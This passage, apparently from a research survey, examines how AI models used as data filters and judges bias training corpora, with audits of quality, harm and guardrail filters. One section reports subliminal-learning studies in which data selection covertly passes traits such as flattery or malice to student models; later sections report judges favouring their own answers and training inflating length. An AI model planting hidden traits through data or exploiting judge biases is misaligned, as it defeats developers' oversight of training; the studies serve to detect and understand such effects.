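Filters can favour long pages too. In *Repetition over Diversity*, random German web pages averaged 786 tokens, while those that passed a filter for information value averaged 1,494. Longer pages may contain more information, so this difference alone is not evidence of bias.

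A rating model may misjudge text in a language it does not understand well, and these errors are harder to check. The clearest evidence concerns harm labels, not quality ratings. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, had 17 models label 5,000 Bangla social media comments with categories such as harassment, violence or not hateful. GPT-4o Mini reached an F1 score of only 42.4% when the prompt gave the identity "politician". Labels also shifted with the wording of the instructions, and larger models were not reliably better. People also often disagree about hate speech, so some of these errors reflect the difficulty of the task.

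Other evidence suggests that a filter can work well outside the language of its training examples. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on DCLM's English reference texts, using embeddings that place similar sentences in different languages close together. They used it to select French, German and Chinese web pages, and models trained on those pages improved by 2% to 4%.

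However, these are three of the best-resourced languages, and average scores can hide gaps. In a separate experiment, Seto and colleagues compared Chinese educational pages with English ones translated into Chinese. Models trained on the translations did worse on a Chinese test of academic knowledge, apparently because the English pages covered fewer of the relevant topics. A filter that learned its standard from English might likewise leave out subjects that matter mostly to Chinese readers.

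*Repetition over Diversity* found that models trained on one published filtered German dataset did worse than models trained on random German web text, averaging 33.1% on six tests against 34.4%. Each model had 350 million parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The paper attributes the lower score to the small, weak models that the dataset's developers used as raters and classifiers. But the dataset's documents were also very short, at 296 tokens on average, and the training run repeated them almost five times, so weak ratings may not fully explain the result.

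### How a small bias changes the corpus

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 useful documents, 5,000 of them in one dialect. The rating model scores the dialect a little too low, so the filter keeps 40% of the useful dialect documents and 70% of the other useful documents.

| | Useful documents | Kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 5,000 | 2,000 | 5% | 2.9% |
| Other | 95,000 | 66,500 | 95% | 97.1% |

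The dialect loses over 40% of its share. Yet the filter keeps 68.5% of useful documents overall, compared with 70% without the bias, so a developer who looked only at the overall rate would see almost no difference. Running the remaining documents through a second filter with the same rates would reduce the dialect's share to 1.7%.

The bias behind these numbers need not be large. If the scores of useful documents follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point, a penalty of about 0.4 points would lower the retention rate from 70% to 40%. In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment, a change of style moved the average score by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

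The same penalty has a larger effect when the filter is stricter. If the developer raises the threshold until only 10% of the other useful documents pass, about 2% of the dialect documents pass, and the dialect's share of the useful text drops to about 1%. Few documents score far above the average, and a small penalty removes a large proportion of those that do. Filters that keep only the top tenth of documents, such as DCLM's, are therefore especially sensitive to small rating errors.

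### Whether selection alone can pass on a trait

A rating model might also pass on traits unrelated to the text it selects, such as a favourite animal or a tendency to flatter. This idea comes from research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

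In that experiment the teacher writes the training data, whereas a filter only chooses among existing examples. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that choosing can be enough. They started from ordinary preference data, in which each prompt *p* has a preferred response *r*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected response *r*<sup>−</sup>. They wrote an instruction *s* that describes a trait, such as "You really love owls", and measured how much it shifts a model towards the preferred response:

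*w* = [log P(*r*<sup>+</sup> | *p*, *s*) − log P(*r*<sup>−</sup> | *p*, *s*)] − [log P(*r*<sup>+</sup> | *p*) − log P(*r*<sup>−</sup> | *p*)]

If the preferred response leads by 2.0 without the instruction and by 2.5 with it, then *w* is 0.5. Neither response has to mention owls. The method, called logit-linear selection, keeps the pairs with the highest *w* and trains a student on them without the instruction. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), notes on a lecture by one of the method's inventors, reports that students acquired the trait even though the researchers had first removed examples directly related to it. Some students trained only on English began to answer in another language.

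Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation. The log-probability of a response is close to the product of two vectors, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and response together:

log P(*r* | *p*, *s*) ≈ *ψ*(*p*, *r*) · *φ*(*s*)

Adding the instruction moves the model in the direction *v* = *φ*(*s*) − *φ*(∅), where ∅ stands for no instruction. Almost every example points very slightly towards *v* or away from it. In a random sample these tendencies mostly cancel. If the selected examples all lean the same way, the tendencies add up, and training on those examples moves the student in that direction. Inspecting individual examples would reveal little because each one's effect is so small.

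If different models represent text in similar ways, the same selection should affect them all. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. From 740,000 preference pairs, they used a 1-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 for flattery and another 25,000 for malice, then trained that model and four unrelated ones on each set. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the trait more than training on a random subset did.

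Quality filters, however, do not score text against an instruction to be malicious. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary data cleaning. The researchers made eight versions of each of 8,000 photographs, with tiny differences in cropping, colour and compression. They trained "curator" models to name the owl as their favourite animal. For each photograph, the curators chose the version for which they gave the human-written caption the highest probability. None of the instructions, photographs or captions concerned owls.

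In all four models tested, students trained on these choices gave the owl a higher probability than students of neutral curators did. The effect on their answers was mostly small. When asked to pick from eight animals, Qwen3-VL students chose the owl 39.1% of the time instead of 28.6%, but the increase in the other three models was about one percentage point or less. Kim and colleagues found no consistent increase when the question listed no animals.

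| Experiment | What the model does | Where its trait comes from | Effect on a different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Writes the examples | An instruction | Weak |
| Logit-linear selection | Selects preference pairs | An instruction used in scoring | Yes |
| Near-identical images | Selects one of eight versions | Earlier training | None of four tests met the researchers' criterion |

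The effect also depends on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Feng and colleagues found that the effect is stronger under LoRA but does not require it. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, the smallest LoRA student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 lists, the student trained without LoRA also acquired the preference strongly. On selected preference pairs, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model increased the effect. Measures that developers might use to limit unwanted changes can therefore strengthen this effect.

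These experiments show that selection can pass on a trait when the selecting model has a strong one and the student's training favours it, but not that ordinary quality filters do so. The researchers created the traits deliberately and studied fine-tuning, whereas most web filters select text for pretraining. When Kim and colleagues used curators with a much weaker preference for owls, the effect shrank and no longer met their criterion in any model. Hu and colleagues mention early reports of similar effects in data not built for the purpose.

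They also look for hidden traits by searching for the written instruction that best accounts for a dataset as a whole. From the pairs selected for malice, one recovered instruction began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI", while random pairs almost always produced generic instructions. Such checks are useful because data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

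### Ways to reduce the errors

Combining several rating models, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-CC, does little to correct a bias that the models share. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that such biases exist, because classifiers based on three different raters all gave higher scores to the rewritten pages. Nemotron-CC's rule of taking the highest score may make this worse, since a single inflated score is enough to raise a page's final score.

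The evidence is better for scoring separate properties separately. *Repetition over Diversity* reports that some low-scoring pages in samples from FineWeb-Edu were informative but not written to teach, so it builds three German filters, for coherence, information value and educational quality. The information filter kept 43.5 million documents and the educational filter kept 30.2 million, so at least 13 million documents rated informative failed the educational filter.

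| Training text | Average of six tests | Easy science questions (ARC) | Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.4% | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| Coherent | 36.5% | 42.7% | 38.3% |
| Informative | 38.0% | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| Educational | 38.6% | 50.9% | 36.5% |
| All three | 39.2% | 50.6% | 37.6% |

The educational filter was best for science questions but worse than the other two for predicting the last word of a passage. A single quality score would have hidden this difference. Requiring all three properties gave the best average, though only by 0.6 points, and it brings back the original problem of rejecting informative pages that do not teach.

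Human ratings are the only direct check on the rating model's part of the error, but the sample needs planning. If 10% of a crawl is useful and 5% of the useful pages are in the dialect, a random sample of 1,000 pages will contain only about five useful dialect pages, too few to estimate a retention rate. A developer would need to collect extra pages from the groups and subjects it wants to check, including pages that the filter rejected, and have people who know the dialect rate them. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed with 100 documents that such a comparison is feasible, but they did not test whether correcting the ratings produces a better model.

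With those ratings, a developer could set a separate threshold for each domain or language. In the example, lowering the threshold for the dialect until 70% of its useful documents pass would restore its 5% share, but would also let in more poor dialect pages. Messmer and colleagues kept different fractions of the documents in different languages, but they did this to reach a target number of tokens, not to correct the ratings. *MIRA* goes further by writing separate quality criteria for each group of sources, but it still recommends human review because a model helps to write the criteria.

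## Audits of whose writing and which subjects the filters remove

An auditor can test how a filter treats different writers and subjects without knowing how it works. The auditor labels a set of documents by author, place, dialect or subject, runs the filter on them and compares what share of each group it keeps. People then read some of the rejected documents to judge whether the filter was right to remove them.

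If a filter keeps a share *r*<sub>g</sub> of one group's documents and a share *r* of all documents, the group's share of the corpus changes by a simple factor:

share after = share before × *r*<sub>g</sub> / *r*

A filter can retain one group's pages at a lower rate than another's without making mistakes, because the pages may be shorter, contain more advertising or cover different subjects. Auditors can use regression to separate some of these causes, but they have to read the rejected pages to learn how many were useful. Web pages also seldom state who wrote them, so auditors usually rely on another program to guess, which makes the group labels uncertain. Most pipelines apply several filters in turn, so auditors can easily blame an AI model for removing pages that were actually removed by a list of forbidden words.

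### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues audited a replica of the classifier OpenAI used to filter GPT-3's web text. The replica is a small statistical model that uses only words and short phrases. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl, then ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are a useful test because they contain roughly the same type of writing but come from widely varying places.

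The classifier scores each article by estimating the probability that it is high quality. The researchers matched 968 of the schools to official statistics and used regression to predict each school's average score. The score was 6.9 percentage points lower in an entirely rural county than in an entirely urban one. It rose 0.6 points for every 10-point increase in the share of local adults with a degree, and 1 point for each doubling of local home values.

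Each of these effects is modest, but they add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 10 points between two schools of the same size and type if one is in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000, and the other is in an 80% rural county where those figures are 20% and $150,000. But the regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, so many schools will not fit the pattern.

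An article's subject affected its score more than where the student lived. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The regression on schools did not include subject or length, so it cannot show whether the classifier penalises rural students' language or whether those students write shorter articles on subjects that score lower. Both would affect the corpus in the same way, but they would need different remedies.

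Gururangan and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with other standards of quality. The classifier gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. On 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. It scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than amateur fan fiction.

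### Ten filters on 10 million websites

The largest of these audits covers the web more broadly. For *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creator. They used these descriptions to label each site by subject, country and whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and to extract individuals' stated occupations. They then ran ten filters on a page from each site other than the description.

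Five of the filters score a page's quality with a small statistical model. Lucy and colleagues compared them by looking at the highest-scoring 10% and lowest-scoring 10% of pages for each filter. If a filter's scores were unrelated to subject, each group would contain about 10% of every subject's pages.

| What the filter treats as good text | Subject with most pages in the top tenth | Subject with most pages in the bottom tenth |
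|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit (the GPT-3 replica) | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Pages popular on Reddit | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia, using a classifier | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning services, 22% |
| Wikipedia, using a measure of how predictable the text is | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% |

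A filter's preferences depend mostly on its reference texts, but also on its method. The filter trained on pages popular on Reddit put 43% of game developers' pages in its top tenth and 31% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. The two filters based on Wikipedia alone ranked subjects quite differently, with a correlation of 0.38 between them. The one that measures predictability behaved more like a program for identifying English, with a correlation of 0.86.

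Another filter uses hand-written rules about length, repetition and symbols instead of a model. DeepMind developed these rules for its Gopher model. They removed 47% of pages about women's fashion but only 19% of pages about law. Lucy and colleagues read 20 random pages from each of several heavily filtered subjects and found many lists of product names and specifications, from pages that had probably relied on pictures. Many of the removals may therefore be reasonable, since a language model learns little from such lists.

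Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. The Gopher rules removed more of organisations' pages (28.3%) than of individuals' (25.9%), partly because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. All five statistical quality filters gave somewhat lower scores to the pages of people in less prestigious occupations, but the relationship was weak.

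The clearest geographical differences came from the four remaining filters, which identify English rather than judge quality. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Many East Asian sites sell equipment, a subject that these filters score low, but pages from Asia still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for subject and length. Some pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained names that caused the program to misclassify them. The audit probably understates this problem, because the researchers had already excluded pages that another language identifier rated as unlikely to be English.

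A developer who saw few Asian pages in a finished corpus might suspect the quality classifier and retrain it, but retraining would not restore pages that the language check had already removed.

### Images and their captions

Developers of image models use a different kind of filter, based on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both images and text into embeddings. The filter keeps an image and its caption if their embeddings are similar enough, which is meant to remove pairs whose captions do not describe the images. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a public collection of captioned web images, and kept the 30% with the highest similarity.

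Language had a large effect. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of these passed. By the formula above, English captions would make up about 57% of the filtered dataset. Hong and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on English captions, which makes its embeddings represent other languages less well. Among the other languages, western European ones such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates.

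Captions that mentioned lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity terms. To study gender and age, the researchers ran Amazon's face-analysis software on about 11,000 images with a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Images labelled as young girls passed more often than those labelled as young boys, but among adults, images labelled male passed more often.

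Hong and colleagues report that the filter generally removes a larger share of images from groups that already had fewer, but their results for race do not fit this pattern well. Images they labelled Asian passed least often, followed by those labelled White, which made up two thirds of the sample. Images labelled Black passed most often. The race labels came from comparing CLIP embeddings with a database of faces, so the filter and the labels may share errors. The websites may also explain part of the differences, because some groups' pictures may appear more often on sites with careful captions.

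### Filters that learned from language models' ratings

None of these three audits tested a filter trained on a language model's ratings, so their results don't directly apply to that kind of filter. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, for example, was trained on Llama's ratings of how useful pages would be in schools, not how closely they resembled news sites or Wikipedia. An educational filter might well treat rural school newspapers or Asian websites differently.

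Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores by subject, but they did not label pages by author or place. Lucy and colleagues released their dataset, so a developer could check for differences by author and place with fairly little work. They could run the FineWeb-Edu classifier on the same websites and compare its retention rates with those of the older filters.

### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

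Harm filters can remove harmless text about a group because it contains the same words as abuse of that group or pornography about it. Dodge and colleagues examined the list of obscene terms used to filter the C4 corpus. They labelled documents by dialect, using a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The list removed 42% of documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

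These differences are large, but the list does not explain most of the shortage of such text. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents in C4. Its share before the list was applied, calculated from the retention rates, was only about 0.11%. The rest must have come from the crawl, C4's other rules or errors in the labels, since the model that assigned them was trained on tweets and may not recognise a dialect in longer, more formal text.

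Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the rejected documents and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the rejected documents with these two words were therefore the kind the filter was meant to remove. But the filter was a word list rather than a model, and because it ignored context, it also removed many ordinary documents about gay people.

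In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared this list with six other filters. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from a 2024 crawl and matched the people named in them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of these people, and 21.5% of the mentions were of women. The table combines the study's Western and post-colonial groups, and the last column follows from its counts.

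| Filter | Type | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list | Word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase | Word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| Perspective | Toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 21.5% |
| Dolma's fastText | Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| profanity-check | Toxicity classifier | 0.2% | 0.8% | 21.4% |
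| Resemblance to Wikipedia | Quality classifier | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | Quality classifier | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women less visible in training data. The effect is consistent in direction but small across the whole corpus. Even C4's list lowered women's share of mentions by only about a third of a percentage point, and for Perspective the difference between women and men was about four mentions in each sample. The quality classifiers changed the balance much more, and in women's favour.

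The effect is larger for some groups of women. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common occupations for Western women in the full sample. Many people would want a filter to remove such text, but developers who remove it without checking may also lose biographies and news reports about the same women.

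The study also shows that harm filters differ in what they remove. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's fastText classifier flagged. A quality filter cannot replace a harm filter either. The classifier based on pages popular on Reddit kept 69% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences.

### Guardrail models and human readers

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to language models. The researchers tested two word lists, two small classifiers and three guardrails, which are language models that developers normally use to check a chatbot's prompts and answers. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which was released with a safety benchmark. From about 100,000 web documents, the researchers took 72,659 sentences that at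 least one word list or small classifier had flagged and 257,210 that none had flagged.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two systems would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of sentences on which the two systems agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60 with each other but only 0.34 and 0.30 with Llama Guard. Both agreed more closely with C4's word list, at about 0.50, than with Llama Guard. The developers' different definitions of harm probably explain part of this, because Llama Guard's rules give more weight to privacy and intellectual property.

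The researchers then compared how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned different groups.

| System | Type | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list | Word list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | Word list | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's fastText | Small classifier | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Small classifier | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
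| Llama Guard | Language model | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Language model | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Language model | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Stranisci and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often. The large differences between groups come from C4's word list and the three language models. The two small classifiers treated the groups almost alike, and Hatebase flagged transgender people less often than others because its list of slurs contains few terms for them.

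These percentages cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they do not mean that C4's list removes 61% of all sentences about women. They may not even show which groups the list flags most often. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the filters together flag 100 about group A and 200 about group B. If the word list flags 80 of those 100 and 100 of those 200, its share of the flagged sentences is 80% for A and 50% for B, but it has flagged 8% of all sentences about A and 10% of all sentences about B.

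For women, the earlier study by Stranisci and Hardmeier resolves the doubt about C4's list, since it used all mentions and also found a higher rate for women than for men. The figures for transgender people have no such support. The same caution applies to the audit's most extreme result, which was for sentences that mentioned Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them and C4's list flagged 99.3%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. The high rates might reflect a few pornographic sites that advertise performers by nationality, rather than a general tendency to flag text about the region.

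Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences to check whether the systems were right. For each one, they weighed the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. The sentences they wanted to keep included medical advice, political opinions and a film review that mentioned a drag queen.

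The 88.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much of the text removed by harm filters is harmless. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be the harder cases. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46, and two people cannot represent the range of views on what is harmful. They also judged single sentences, whereas a filter may have removed a whole page because of other text on it. Some of their decisions are also debatable. For example, they recommended keeping an advertisement for escorts in Hyderabad partly because "some sex worker could feel unrepresented" without it.

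The study also used the guardrails outside their usual role. Their developers trained them to judge conversations, and a sentence from a web page can look like a strange or suspicious request when presented as a user's message. The study therefore gives a reason to test a guardrail before using it to filter training text, but it does not measure how well a language model would filter such text with a prompt written for the task.

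The filters may also have missed harmful text. Each guardrail labeled as unsafe between 1.5% and 4.2% of the sentences that no filter had flagged. About two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the word lists and classifiers were not designed to detect. The students disagreed with most of the guardrails' labels in their own sample, so these figures are a poor guide to how much harmful text the filters missed.

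### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some developers deliberately remove whole subjects to keep a model from helping people build weapons. A model that never learned the information is harder to misuse. The usual alternative, training the finished model to refuse such requests, offers little protection once the model's weights are public, because anyone can train it further, and a few hundred steps are often enough to undo the refusals.

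*Deep Ignorance* tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers had a Llama model extract a list of technical terms from biology papers. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The final stage used a smaller, more specialised collection, and the word list alone would have removed 9.4% of its documents. A small classifier checked the flagged documents before removal and classified nearly half of them as acceptable, so only 5.0% of the collection's documents were removed.

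The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored low on questions about dangerous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards could. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined further training with such information.

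Removing whole documents also removes harmless text that appears beside a dangerous passage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the tokens on the unwanted subject. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a neighbouring subject to preserve. They labelled each token with a small classifier, then either ignored the medical tokens during training or replaced them with a placeholder.

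After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. In a comparison of smaller models, token filtering also harmed the prediction of biology articles less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest filtered models scored at about chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

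Medicine was only a stand-in, but a filter that wrongly classed part of it as dangerous might remove that knowledge just as thoroughly, and the model's scores on other subjects would show little sign of the loss. This is a real risk, since the text removed for *Deep Ignorance* included nontechnical discussions of COVID-19. Developers who remove a subject therefore need to test the model on the useful subjects closest to it, as Rathi and Radford did with biology.

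## Models choosing examples for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers work with thousands or millions of examples instead of billions of pages, so they can run a large language model on every one. They use this model to choose which answers a new model should imitate, and call it a judge when it grades or compares answers. Developers also use a model's own successes and failures to choose which tasks to train it on.

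### Scoring instructions and answers

In instruction tuning, a model learns from instructions paired with good answers. Alpaca, an early dataset of this kind, had 52,002 examples. An OpenAI model wrote the answers, and many of the answers were wrong or irrelevant. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT score the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They trained LLaMA models on the full set, the filtered set and a random set the same size as the filtered one.

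Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter models' answers to 160 prompts. The model trained on filtered data won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64 against the one trained on the full dataset. On the MMLU knowledge test, it scored 46.1%, compared with 45.0% for the model trained on random examples and 47.9% for the one trained on the full dataset.

The filter kept 85 of 718 coding examples, or 12%, compared with 18% of all examples, so coding fell from 1.4% of the dataset to 0.9%. The smaller filtered model matched or beat its unfiltered counterpart on 22 of 29 skills but showed no advantage in coding. Chen, Li and colleagues attribute this to the filter keeping a smaller share of the coding examples. The counts do not show whether ChatGPT underrated the code or the OpenAI model's code was bad more often than its prose.

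Developers still select data this way. For *LegalOne* (2026), a family of legal models, the developers used a general language model to score each example from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including the logic of its reasoning, and kept the examples with high scores.

It is less clear how often selecting examples by such scores beats selecting them at random. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, compared popular selection methods across several datasets and tests, and found that they often failed to beat random selection consistently. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for two datasets of about a million examples, though it tested only methods that need no outside judge. By contrast, *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that examples chosen by DeepSeek-V3 trained a small Llama model better than random ones, but cautions that quantity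 may matter more as datasets grow.

Answer length may explain some of the gains from choosing examples with a model. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) compares ways of choosing 6,000 examples from a pool with many poor ones. A model trained on random examples scored 4.93 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test. Choosing examples with a trained quality scorer raised this to 5.67, but choosing the longest answers raised it to 5.65.

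A judge's standards also depend on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a model that judged answers about videos. When most of the sample verdicts in its prompt were acceptances, the model's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. When rejections outnumbered acceptances by the same margin, there was no comparable effect. A developer who uses mostly good answers as examples in the prompt may therefore let in many bad ones.

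### Picking the better of several answers

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a preference dataset of 63,967 instructions, each with answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. Given all four answers together, GPT-4 then scored each from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed the instruction.

GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models. With four drawn at random for each instruction, it would have scored its own answer for about 24% of the instructions, or roughly 15,000. About 43% of the instructions would have had at least one answer from GPT-4 or OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The scores still contained information about human preferences. A reward model (a model that predicts which answer is better) trained only on this dataset agreed with people 66.8% of the time across four other datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

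Developers can also train on only the best answer, a method called rejection sampling. In one version, described in *Vela* (2026), a Qwen model answered each of 100,000 tasks four times, and the developers kept tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8. A much larger Qwen model then made four attempts at each remaining task. The developers kept its best attempt only if that attempt scored higher than the smaller model's average, which left about 75,000 examples.

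In reinforcement learning, a judge can score answers as the model produces them, so the judge's preferences shape the model directly. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with five different judges, all using the same written criteria. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The choice of judge therefore changed the score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.039 gained by training with the weakest judge.

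Training with the judges also made the model's answers longer. The share that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% before training to 97% after training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share was 43%, but it fell to 0.2% when Liu and colleagues penalised length during training, and the score rose slightly.

### Whether judges favour their own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence that models favour their own text. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between their own summaries and those of another model or a person. When two models judged the same pairs, their support for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, which could not happen if both applied the same standard. GPT-4 recognised its own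 summaries 73.5% of the time, and models trained to recognise their own text came to favour it more.

A good model's preference for its own answers may be justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on problems with checkable answers. On mathematics problems where only one of two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

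A judge that prefers its own inferior answer may not be showing favouritism, because a model that cannot solve a problem may be unable to recognise the solution, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer and measured how often the judge chose it. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. When they reran the news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than those of other models. Some larger models still showed a clear bias, especially on MMLU.

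The control would not reveal a general preference for model-written text, like the one discussed earlier for product descriptions, because both inferior answers come from models and the preference would favor them equally.

Other recent studies do find a preference for related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open model families compare answers that none of them had written. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three. These answers were also more predictable to the judge in the same family, by a factor of about two per token, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Much of the preference may therefore be for familiar text, although the analysis cannot prove the cause.

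Models can favor their own answers even when the criteria are clear. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, though such mistakes were rare because its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On simple writing instructions such as "no commas", only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias. *UDA* (2025) reports that some models rate their own answers lower than other judges do.

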